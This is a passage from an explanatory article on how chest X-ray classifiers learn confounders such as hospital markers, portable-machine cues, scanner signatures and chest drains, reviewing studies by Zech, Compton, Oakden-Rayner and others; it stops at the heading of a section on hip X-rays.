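# Hospital markers, scanner signatures and other confounders learned by medical imaging models

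## Chest X-ray classifiers, confounders and shortcuts

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that estimates the probability that a chest radiograph shows each finding on a fixed list, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Most are now neural networks trained on large archives of radiographs with recorded diagnoses. Some score well because they learned to recognise something that accompanied the disease in the training images, such as the hospital, the X-ray machine or a metal letter on the film, instead of the disease itself. Researchers documented this problem in pneumonia detectors in 2018 and in COVID-19 detectors from 2020, and it has persisted through several changes in network design.

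### How a chest radiograph is made

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the chest onto a detector. Bone, fluid and metal absorb the rays and appear white, while air-filled lung appears dark. For the standard image, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and holds a deep breath while the tube fires from about six feet behind. Radiologists call this the posteroanterior (PA) view because the beam enters at the back and leaves at the front.

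For patients who cannot stand, a radiographer wheels a portable machine to the bed, puts the detector behind the patient's back and takes the X-ray from the front, which gives the anteroposterior (AP) view. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* (Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues, 2009) gives the usual distance for these films as 40 inches instead of 72. The heart lies near the front of the chest, so it is further from the detector in this view and casts a bigger shadow, which the short distance enlarges again. Lying down also shifts blood towards the top of the lungs, which is normal in that position but would look abnormal on a standing film. Fluid around the lung settles at the base with a curved upper edge when the patient is upright, but spreads out into a haze when the patient lies down.

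A radiologist checks the view first and allows for its effects, but a network may not. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, warn that a model trained on too few AP films can report an enlarged heart when the projection has only made the heart look larger. Less obviously, a patient imaged with a portable machine was probably too ill to get to the radiology department, so someone who knows only the machine type can guess at serious disease with better than even odds.

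### What else gets into the picture

Every radiograph should show which side of the patient is left and which is right. Radiographers traditionally do this by placing a laterality marker, a metal L or R that is opaque to X-rays, in the beam before the exposure. Digital systems let staff add the letter on screen afterwards, which has led to more wrong and missing markers, according to *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use*. The metal markers also look different from one hospital to the next, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

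Text in the image is another possible confounder. X-ray machines often write the patient's position, the time and sometimes the patient's name into the pixels, and the original image underneath can't be recovered. To prepare the dataset described in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) ran text-recognition software over the images, painted black boxes over anything that might identify a patient, and kept the rest. Reviewers then checked 6,900 images by hand and set 180 aside for a second look. One common reason was text naming a place in the hospital, such as "MICU", the medical intensive care unit. None of the 180 identified a patient, so the ward name is harmless for privacy, but it is a strong hint for a network learning to spot severe disease.

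X-rays of sick patients also show medical devices such as breathing tubes, central lines, chest drains and pacemaker wires. Support devices appear in 56% of examinations in the training set of *CheXpert*, the Stanford collection released by Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019). They are more common than any disease labelled in the dataset; definite pneumonia, for example, appears in 2.4% of examinations.

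Finally, processing leaves traces over the whole image. Machines and their software produce images that differ in contrast, sharpness and noise, and these differences together make up a scanner signature. The people who publish the images may then process them further. For *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) shrank radiographs of roughly 2000 by 3000 pixels to 1024 by 1024 and rescaled the brightness. Bustos and colleagues rescaled the brightness but kept the full size, and Johnson and colleagues changed nothing except for adding the black boxes. Some releases also compress the files. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that such steps leave characteristic intensity patterns and that most public collections do not document them.

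### The four public collections

Much of the research in this field rests on four collections, each from a single hospital or research centre.

| Collection | Hospital | Years | Images | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | Text-mining tools plus handwritten rules |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | Released with reports; researchers usually apply the CheXpert rules |
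| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | Handwritten rules, with an "uncertain" label |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | 2009–2017 | over 160,000 | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest |

The datasets differ in their patients as well as in where they were collected. Johnson and colleagues selected people who had a chest film in the emergency department, then included every chest film those people had at the hospital over the six years. About a third of the images are portable AP films. Rafferty and Rajan describe the collection as intensive-care data, but Johnson and colleagues selected more broadly than that. ChestX-ray14 contains only frontal views, while the other three datasets include side views.

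Labelling hundreds of thousands of images by eye would have taken too long, so the labels come from reports that radiologists had already written. The CheXpert labeller, for example, searches the summary section of a report for phrases from a long list that radiologists drew up. It then applies grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label per finding. It has to check for uncertainty before negation, because a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) contains the word "exclude", which normally signals a negative. Uncertain labels are common. For pneumonia, Irvin and colleagues count 15,658 uncertain examinations and 4,576 positive ones.

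The labelling rules make mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report that ends by finding nothing "to suggest pneumonia", but the CheXpert labeller marked it as pneumonia. Rules can also be less accurate on another hospital's reports. When Wang and colleagues checked the ChestX-ray14 rules on reports from their own institution, 89% of the reports marked as pneumonia did describe it. On reports from Indiana the figure was 44%, though there were few pneumonia reports to check. The label "pneumonia" therefore means something slightly different in each collection. Even a correct label records only what a radiologist wrote, whereas doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and laboratory tests as well as the X-ray.

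### What a classifier learns

During training, the network takes an image and outputs a probability *p* for each finding. It then receives a penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, of −log *p* if the label is positive and −log(1 − *p*) if it is negative. For a positive label, a confident right answer (*p* = 0.9) gives a penalty of 0.11, and a confident wrong one (*p* = 0.1) gives 2.30. The simplest version that Irvin and colleagues tried adds the penalties for all 14 findings and ignores uncertain labels. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, typically about seven million of them, to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this over many batches of images.

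No term in that formula refers to the lungs, so a network that lowers the penalty by reading a letter in the corner of the film scores the same as one that lowers it equally by finding an infected lobe.

The networks fall into a few families. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns such as edges, and its later layers detect combinations of those patterns. ResNet and DenseNet are the convolutional designs that appear most often. A vision transformer (ViT, or a variant called Swin) cuts the image into square patches and uses an operation called attention to weigh each patch against others, near or far. Image–text models learn from radiographs and text together. Some learn to match an image to its report, and others, such as *CXR-LLaVA*, attach an image-reading network to a language model that writes answers. *CXR-LLaVA* was trained on data from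 the same sources, with 374,881 labelled radiographs, including images from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest, and 217,699 radiographs with reports, all from MIMIC.

### Measuring a classifier

Zech and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. An internal test uses images that the network has never seen, from the same hospitals that supplied the training data. An external test uses images from other hospitals. Suppose a pneumonia classifier scores five films in each:

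| Test | Scores, two films with pneumonia | Scores, three films without | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| External | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

AUC (also AUROC) is the probability that a random diseased film gets a higher score than a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. Each test here has six pairs of one diseased and one healthy film. In the internal test, the classifier orders five pairs correctly and ranks the diseased film at 0.6 below the healthy film at 0.7 in the other.

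Precision and recall require a cut-off score. If the classifier flags every film that scores above 0.5, it flags three in the internal test, including both diseased films, so its precision is two thirds and its recall is 100%.

AUC does not show how precision, the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct, changes with prevalence, the share of films that show the disease. This matters in hospitals, where the disease may be rare. If a classifier catches 90% of diseased films and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy ones, its precision is 90% when half the films show disease. When only 10 films in 1,000 do, it raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and precision drops to 8%. The AUC stays the same because the classifier still ranks diseased films above healthy ones equally well.

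### Confounder, shortcut, shift, overfitting

Differences in prevalence also let a classifier score well by identifying the hospital. For example, a training set might contain equal numbers of films from two hospitals, with pneumonia in 80% of films from the first and 20% from the second. A rule that gives every film from the first hospital a high score and every film from the second a low score would have an AUC of 0.80 on new films from the same two hospitals (counting ties as half), without using any information about the lungs. At a third hospital, where the rule would give every film the same score, its AUC would be 0.5.

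The hospital is a **confounder** here, meaning something other than the disease that is associated with the diagnosis and leaves a trace in the image. It is a confounder in the data whether or not anyone trains a model on them. A model's rule for predicting the diagnosis from that trace is a **shortcut**. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a range of such failures under the name shortcut learning, and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions.

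Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the definition with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions instead of the shapes themselves. According to a footnote, a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because of how it is built. Geirhos and colleagues list the training data, the loss and the optimisation procedure alongside network design as influences on which shortcuts are easy to learn. They note that cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. They also argue that collecting more data alone rarely removes the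 opportunities for shortcuts.

**Overfitting** is different from learning a shortcut. An overfitted network has in effect memorised its training images and does badly on any new image, including one from the same hospital. An internal test can reveal overfitting but not a shortcut, because the misleading association is present in the test images too. Zech and colleagues stress this distinction in their own study. They stopped training when performance on separate images stopped improving, and they took every reported result from images outside the training set, so the drops they saw at other hospitals were not overfitting in the usual sense.

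A drop in performance on an external test can come from **domain shift** rather than a shortcut. Hospitals differ in their machines, in the age and illness of their patients, and in how readily their radiologists report pneumonia. These differences can lower the performance of a network that relies only on the lungs. They can also raise it. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy labels might score higher on an external set of clear-cut, carefully labelled cases.

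Passing an external test doesn't prove that a model is free of shortcuts, because the test exposes a shortcut only if the association breaks somewhere in the new data. For example, hospitals everywhere tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. A network that raises its pneumonia score whenever it detects a portable film might therefore perform well at many hospitals, yet be of little use to a doctor at the bedside, where all the films are portable.

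### Readable cues and used cues

A cue is any image feature, medical or not, that a model could use to predict the label. Researchers often conflate two claims about cues that need different evidence.

A cue is readable if some model can extract it from the image. Researchers show this by training a network on that task alone. Zech and colleagues did this for hospitals, with near-perfect results, and Rafferty and Rajan did it for the four public collections. Rafferty and Rajan kept only PA views, which removed the easiest clue to an image's source, but their network still identified the source almost without error (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.993). The collections therefore carry strong signatures, but the result doesn't show whether a pneumonia classifier uses them, because the network that identified the collections was trained separately for that task.

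A classifier uses a cue if the cue changes its output, and showing this requires an intervention. One option is to alter the cue in an image, for instance by swapping the hospital marker while leaving the lungs unchanged, and check whether the pneumonia score changes. Another is to change how strongly the cue correlates with the disease in the training data, retrain the model, and compare the results. Both take more work than training a network to identify hospitals. If the score does not change when the marker is swapped, the classifier was not relying on the marker for that image, even if another network can easily read it.

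## Pneumonia detection across three hospital systems, 2018

### Radiologist-level scores at one hospital

The NIH Clinical Center released its chest radiographs in September 2017. Within two months, a Stanford group led by the computer scientist Andrew Ng had trained a pneumonia detector, CheXNet, on them (Rajpurkar, Irvin et al., 2017). CheXNet was a 121-layer DenseNet pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The group shrank each radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels and counted every one without a pneumonia label as negative.

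Four Stanford radiologists labeled 420 films set aside to compare CheXNet with doctors. There was no agreed right answer, so each reader's score, whether radiologist or network, was the average of its F1 scores against each of the others. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.005 to 0.084. One radiologist scored 0.442, slightly above the network. All the scores are low because the readers often disagreed about which films showed pneumonia.

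The public claims were bolder. The university announced the work in Stanford News' *Stanford algorithm can diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists* (2017). BigDATAwire (2017) reproduced a tweet in which Ng asked whether radiologists should be worried about their jobs. In *Stanford researchers’ algorithm diagnoses pneumonia better than doctors* (2017), the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, quoted Rajpurkar as saying, "We no longer need to rely on experts."

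But this test was internal, since all 420 films came from the same hospital as the 98,637 used for training. The limitations Rajpurkar and colleagues discussed were that neither the network nor the radiologists had side views or patient histories.

A year later, the same group (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) tested a successor called CheXNeXt against nine radiologists in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, using the majority vote of three chest specialists as the correct answer. On pneumonia, CheXNeXt had an AUC of 0.851 and the radiologists 0.823, but the difference was not significant. The group was more cautious this time, listing testing at a single institution among the main limitations. By then, Zech and colleagues had already tested the original CheXNet design on X-rays from other hospitals.

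### The three collections

They assembled 158,323 frontal radiographs from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Films labelled pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
| Source of labels | Text-mining rules | Software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports | Curators who read the reports |

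Pneumonia was about 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the other two hospital systems because its patients were different and its definition of a positive film was looser. At least three quarters of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, mostly on inpatient wards, whereas every Indiana film came from an outpatient. Mount Sinai also counted a film as positive if the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility.

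Errors by the labelling software probably don't explain the gap. In the study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 122 reports it had not seen. It caught 34 of the 41 that people had marked as pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81. People had marked 34% of these reports as positive, the same share that the software marked positive in the whole collection.

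The team trained three copies of the network: one on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. Like CheXNet, each was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet that took images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each network learned to predict nine findings, but the team evaluated only its pneumonia score. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai collections by patient, using 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, so that no patient appeared in more than one group. They kept all the Indiana films for external testing.

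### Scores at home and elsewhere

The table gives the AUC of each network on each set of test films. Internal tests are in bold.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **0.750** | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | **0.802** | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | **0.931** | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues found that external scores were significantly lower than internal scores in three of five comparisons. The NIH network scored lower at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network at the NIH, and the jointly trained network at Indiana. The two single-hospital networks also scored lower at Indiana than at the hospitals where they were trained, but Indiana had too few pneumonia cases to rule out chance.

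The jointly trained network (bottom row) scored higher on the pooled films (0.931) than on the Mount Sinai films (0.805) or the NIH films (0.733) that made up the pool. The network and the images are the same in all three tests, so the difference must come from the pairs that only the pooled test contains, where one film is from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Training on both hospitals hardly changed the network's performance within either one (0.805 instead of 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 instead of 0.750 at the NIH).

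The pooled network's 0.815 at Indiana was the highest of the three, but its 0.931 on the pooled test films was a poor guide to how it would do at a new hospital. If a hospital used the network for screening and set the cut-off score to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it would get false alarms on 29% of the pneumonia-free films in the pooled test set and 77% of those at Indiana. At Indiana, that means about 2,900 false alarms to catch 38 of the 39 cases.

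The predicted probabilities transferred even less well than the rankings. A calibration plot compares predicted probabilities with how often the disease is present, and a slope of 1 means the two rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH films and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai films, so neither network's percentages could be taken literally at the other hospital.

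### How far the hospital alone gets you

After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a deliberately trivial model that ignored the image and gave every film the average pneumonia rate of its hospital. It had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test films, higher than either single-hospital network had on films from its own hospital.

This follows from the definition of AUC. Let *a* be Mount Sinai's share of the test films with pneumonia, and *b* its share of the test films without. Now draw one film of each kind at random. The trivial model ranks the pair correctly if the film with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *b*). If both films are from the same hospital, their scores tie and the pair counts as half. That happens with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Adding these up gives:

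AUC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

The test set had 8,388 films from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2%, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai films and 265 of the NIH films show pneumonia, while 5,519 and 21,797 don't. Mount Sinai's share of the films with pneumonia, *a*, is therefore 2,869/3,134 = 0.915, and its share of the films without it, *b*, is 5,519/27,316 = 0.202. Ranking films by hospital alone then gives an AUC of (1 + *a* − *b*)/2 = 0.857. The published figure is a little higher because pneumonia was slightly more common in Mount Sinai's test films (about 36%, judging by the published accuracy figures) than in its whole collection.

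The same arithmetic helps to explain the 0.931. In about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test, the film with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the film without is from the NIH. In another 25%, both films are from the same hospital, and we know how well the network ranked those pairs. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked at least 98% of the first group correctly.

Some of that would have happened without any information about the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. The network trained only on Mount Sinai films scored 0.862 on the pooled test, which implies that it ranked about 90% of the same pairs correctly. Mount Sinai's patients were older and sicker, and a network could detect this from their lungs, from the portable machine or from both. The jump from 90% to 98% or more came with training on both hospitals, which had barely improved the ranking within either one. This suggests that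 the network had learned which hospital has more pneumonia, but a comparison between such different groups of patients can't confirm it.

### Moving the pneumonia from one hospital to the other

The engineered-prevalence experiment is much more conclusive. Zech and colleagues assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each of two hospitals. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was equal for men and women. The cohorts differed in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. The team trained a new network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out patients from the same cohort and on the Indiana films.

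| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's internal AUC | Network's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The third column comes from the formula above. The last two are the published results.

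This experiment is the paper's main causal evidence, because the team changed the association between hospital and disease while keeping the hospitals, the network design, the number of patients and the overall prevalence the same. The internal score rose whenever the hospital became useful for predicting the diagnosis, whereas it should have stayed roughly the same if the networks had used only the lungs.

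The score also rose both when Mount Sinai had nearly all the pneumonia cases and when the NIH did. Sicker pneumonia patients at Mount Sinai, who would be easier to tell apart from healthy NIH patients, could explain the first increase but not the second.

The size of the effect is also roughly what we would expect if the networks were ranking films by hospital. A network that ranked every film from the high-pneumonia hospital above every film from the other, and matched the jointly trained network within each hospital (AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733), would have an AUC of 0.90 in the cohort most skewed towards Mount Sinai and 0.87 in the one most skewed towards the NIH. The real networks had AUCs of 0.899 and 0.849.

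The evidence that the shortcut did harm at Indiana is weaker. All four skewed networks scored lower there than the balanced one, but the confidence intervals are wide, and the interval for the network most skewed towards Mount Sinai (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with that for the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819). The gap between internal and external scores was significant for each of the four skewed networks but not for the balanced network (*P* = 0.88), though most of the gap in the skewed networks comes from their inflated internal scores. Any loss at Indiana may also be due to less varied training cases, since only about 10 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia in the most skewed cohorts came from the minority hospital.

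The experiment leaves open which trace of the hospital the networks relied on, since everything that distinguishes Mount Sinai from the NIH moved together.

### Markers, corners and the middle of the chest

To study the traces that hospitals leave in X-rays, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify where each image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

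The researchers then looked at which parts of the image identified the hospital. The network's last convolutional layer divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and applying the final weights to the activity in each region gives a separate probability for each hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions (range 21 to 49) were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, and the strongest region on an individual film was often the one with the metal laterality marker.

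The marker was the most conspicuous cue, but the network didn't need it. However, each convolution mixes in information from neighbouring pixels, so a region of the last layer over the lung may still carry some trace of a nearby marker.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cropped the films in four large public collections to a central square before training. With a square of 8 by 8 pixels, a network could tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert films from ChestX-ray14 and PadChest films with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy at telling all four collections apart was 73% at 8 by 8 pixels and 99.4% at 128 by 128. A tiny square from the middle of the chest is very unlikely to include a laterality marker, so the network was probably using the scanner signature or the image processing, which painting over the markers would not remove.

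The networks could recognize the hospital from an image, and the tests on engineered cohorts showed that pneumonia networks used this cue. Mount Sinai's press release, *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems*, conflated the two findings when it said that the networks had "cheated" by using the prevalence at the training institution, a claim that only the engineered cohorts support.

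### Two departments in one hospital

Training and using a network at a single hospital may not avoid these problems, because a network can also learn which department a film came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell inpatient films from emergency department films among Mount Sinai's portable films, of which 28,841 came from inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department. It classified every test film correctly, 5,805 from the wards and 449 from the emergency department.

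The team found out why only later, when they looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with the greyscale inverted, so air appeared white, and the images carried distinctive text showing the side of the body and that the scanner was portable. Anyone who opened a few of these files would have noticed, but researchers who train on tens of thousands of images don't necessarily look at them.

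Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the department is a confounder. But because over 90% of the films came from the wards, the formula above gives an AUC of only 0.51 for a model that sorts by department alone. A cue can therefore be perfectly detectable and still barely help a pneumonia classifier. Zech and colleagues did not test whether their classifier used this one. The danger would be greater at a hospital that divided its patients more evenly between two machines and imaged most of those with the disease on one of them.

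A network may be more likely to use the portable machine itself as a cue. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech's blog post about the preprint, includes heatmaps for a network trained on NIH films. On one film with an enlarged heart, the heart contributed to the positive prediction, as it should, but so did the word PORTABLE and the laterality marker. On another film, taken with a regular machine, the area around the marker lowered the score.

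The pneumonia examples were worse. The network gave one chest X-ray a 5% chance of pneumonia, a prediction at the 97.5th percentile for the dataset. On the heatmap, parts of the suspicious area in the lower right lung counted against pneumonia, and the strongest evidence for it came from the bottom edge of the image.

Zech picked out these few examples, and heatmaps are an inexact guide to what a network uses. The NIH collection doesn't record which films were portable, so he couldn't check how strongly the use of portable machines was associated with each disease. He worried that a model using a rule like this might pass an external test, because portable films are associated with serious illness at other hospitals too. The published paper describes the same risk for chest drains, the tubes that treat a collapsed lung.

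### Thirty-nine cases and three definitions of pneumonia

The study's main statistical weakness is that Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval there for the jointly trained network ran from 0.745 to 0.885, and Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed real drops in performance because there were so few cases. Their abstract describes the two single-hospital networks as having "equivalent" performance at Indiana, but the data are also compatible with a sizeable loss. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and the lower end of its confidence interval at Indiana was 0.674.

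The hospitals' labels also differed. Mount Sinai defined pneumonia more loosely, so a network trained there and tested at the NIH was being tested on a slightly different task. Some of the drop in performance between those hospitals could come from the change in definition rather than from a shortcut. This is less of a concern for the engineered cohorts, because their internal tests used the same mix of definitions as their training data. But even there, a network that learned to recognise Mount Sinai might have been predicting the habits of the hospital's radiologists as much as the health of its patients. The researchers had too little information about the patients to separate these explanations, and they had not written an analysis plan in advance.

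Later work suggests that performance can fall sharply even when the labelling method stays the same. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan trained seven convolutional networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert. The same software had labelled both collections, and they used only PA films, so differences in view can't explain the result either. The average AUC over six labels was between 0.76 and 0.89 on MIMIC-CXR but between 0.50 and 0.58 on CheXpert, which is close to chance. This drop is much bigger than any in the 2018 study, but it is unclear how much of it came from shortcuts rather than other kinds of domain shift. In a few of their other pairings, models scored higher on the external dataset, such as a ResNet trained on CheXpert that scored 0.816 there and 0.880 on PadChest.

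### Pooling hospitals again, 2023

The 2018 study pooled data from only one pair of hospitals. Compton and colleagues did the same with every pair of the four public collections, for nine labels. They trained one DenseNet-121 on films from one hospital and another on films from both, then tested each model on films from the two hospitals.

They divided the test films into four groups (diseased and healthy films from each hospital) and reported the lowest accuracy among the groups, called worst-group accuracy, instead of AUC. A network that uses the hospital to predict disease will do badly on diseased films from the hospital where disease is rare, and on healthy films from the hospital where it is common. A pooled AUC can hide these errors, as the AUC of 0.931 did.

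Adding training films from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). This is surprising, because that hospital also supplied half of the test films. When Compton and colleagues replaced some of the original training films with the second hospital's, keeping the total fixed, the share of comparisons with lower accuracy rose to 51%.

The researchers then checked whether the errors fit a hospital shortcut, which should raise accuracy on films where the shortcut gives the right answer and lower it on films where it gives the wrong one. Both happened in 37 of the 47 cases. There is no obvious reason why better use of information from the lungs would lower accuracy in either group, so this is good evidence that the disease networks used the hospital a film came from.

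They also took the numbers that each disease network computes just before its final prediction and trained a simple linear classifier to identify the hospital from them. The classifier was almost perfectly accurate, even for hospitals that the disease network had never seen in training. The same numbers gave only 70–80% accuracy for the disease. Zech and colleagues had needed a separate network to show that the hospital can be identified from a film, whereas here the information was already present in networks trained only to find disease.

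Adding training data from another hospital almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart, but it seldom improved detection of pneumonia and often made it much worse, even though the prevalence of both conditions varied widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that this is because pneumonia is harder to see, so identifying the hospital helps the network's predictions more. Zech had the same impression from his heatmaps, where the network seemed to rely more on the edges of the image and the labels on it for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart.

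## Chest drains, scanner models and patient records as cues, 2019–2020

The pneumonia networks of 2018 relied on a difference between hospitals. Over the next two years, researchers found similar problems in models for collapsed lungs, broken hips, heart failure and skin cancer, and some of the cues affected predictions even within a single hospital.

### Drains in pneumothorax films

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain to release the trapped air. On X-rays taken after treatment, the drain is often easier to see than the faint edge of the lung. A network that relies on drains will classify many of these X-rays correctly, but only for patients whose doctors have already found the problem. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*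 that an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually benign.

A radiologist reviewing the errors of a DenseNet-121, which Zech had trained on ChestX-ray14 to reproduce CheXNet, noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then labelled the pneumothorax films in the test set by whether they showed a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

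By their count, 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, which is hard to reconcile with the overall AUC of 0.87. If all three AUCs use the same pneumothorax-free films, the overall AUC should be an average of the other two, weighted by the share of pneumothorax cases with and without drains. With 80% drained, that average is 0.91, and 0.87 fits a share nearer 60%. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used newer hand-made labels and listed drains in 1,692 of 2,665 cases (63%) in the test set that comes with the collection. On either count, most of the pneumothorax films show patients already under treatment.

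Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem **hidden stratification**, in which a class contains unlabelled subgroups and a good average score hides a bad score on one of them. Researchers can label likely subgroups in advance, but only those they think of. Reviewing errors, which is how the team found the problem with drains, depends on the reviewer spotting a pattern. The team also tried an automatic method, which grouped the pneumothorax films by the numbers the network computes just before its prediction. Drains were present in 17% of films in the group with more errors and 84% of films in the group with fewer. The same method found almost nothing useful in a collection of bone X-rays.

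A model can perform worse on a subgroup without having learned a shortcut. In the same paper, a hip-fracture network caught 98% of fractures overall but 90% of the subtle ones, presumably because subtle fractures are hard to see. Pneumothoraces without drains could also be harder to detect, for example because they are smaller, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels on films with drains to be more accurate. A drain shortcut would produce a gap like the one between 0.94 and 0.77, but these differences could also explain it.

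Pneumothorax size probably doesn't fully explain why CheXNet does better on cases with drains. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports a test of CheXNet on a separate cohort, with the pneumothoraces grouped by size. Without drains, CheXNet did poorly in every size group, and its scores rose as the share of cases with drains went up. Networks can detect a pneumothorax when no drain is present. The detectors in *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* had AUCs above 0.94 on data that excluded drains, though on different patients.

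### The same gap at a second hospital

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert. Two data science students who had taught themselves to recognise drains labelled CheXpert films until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with drains. The researchers compared these, and 300 pneumothorax cases without drains, against 300 films with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. They ran the same test on NIH films that Oakden-Rayner had labelled.

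| Test films | Mixed cases | All with drains | None with drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (internal) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ChestX-ray14 (external) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

A network that recognised only drains would score 1.0 in the third column and 0.5 in the fourth, so this one must have learned something about the lungs too. More data didn't close the gap. The figures above are for 24,000 training films. With 4,000, all the scores were lower, but the gap was about the same size (0.10 at Stanford and 0.17 at the NIH).

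If the NIH films used for the external test had all come from patients with drains, the network would have scored 0.81, the same as on the mixed films from its original hospital, and would have seemed to transfer perfectly. Doctors in Maryland drain pneumothoraces just as doctors in California do, so the association between drains and pneumothorax persists at another hospital. Pedersen and colleagues cite the same pattern in image–text models.

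None of these tests includes films that show a drain but no pneumothorax. Such films would be the most informative, because a network that relies on drains should wrongly report a pneumothorax on them, but reliable labels for them are scarce. Pedersen and colleagues used automatic drain labels for the NIH films without pneumothorax. When they looked at five of the images, they found a drain in three that the software had marked as having none.

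### Reading the hospital's paperwork from a hip X-ray

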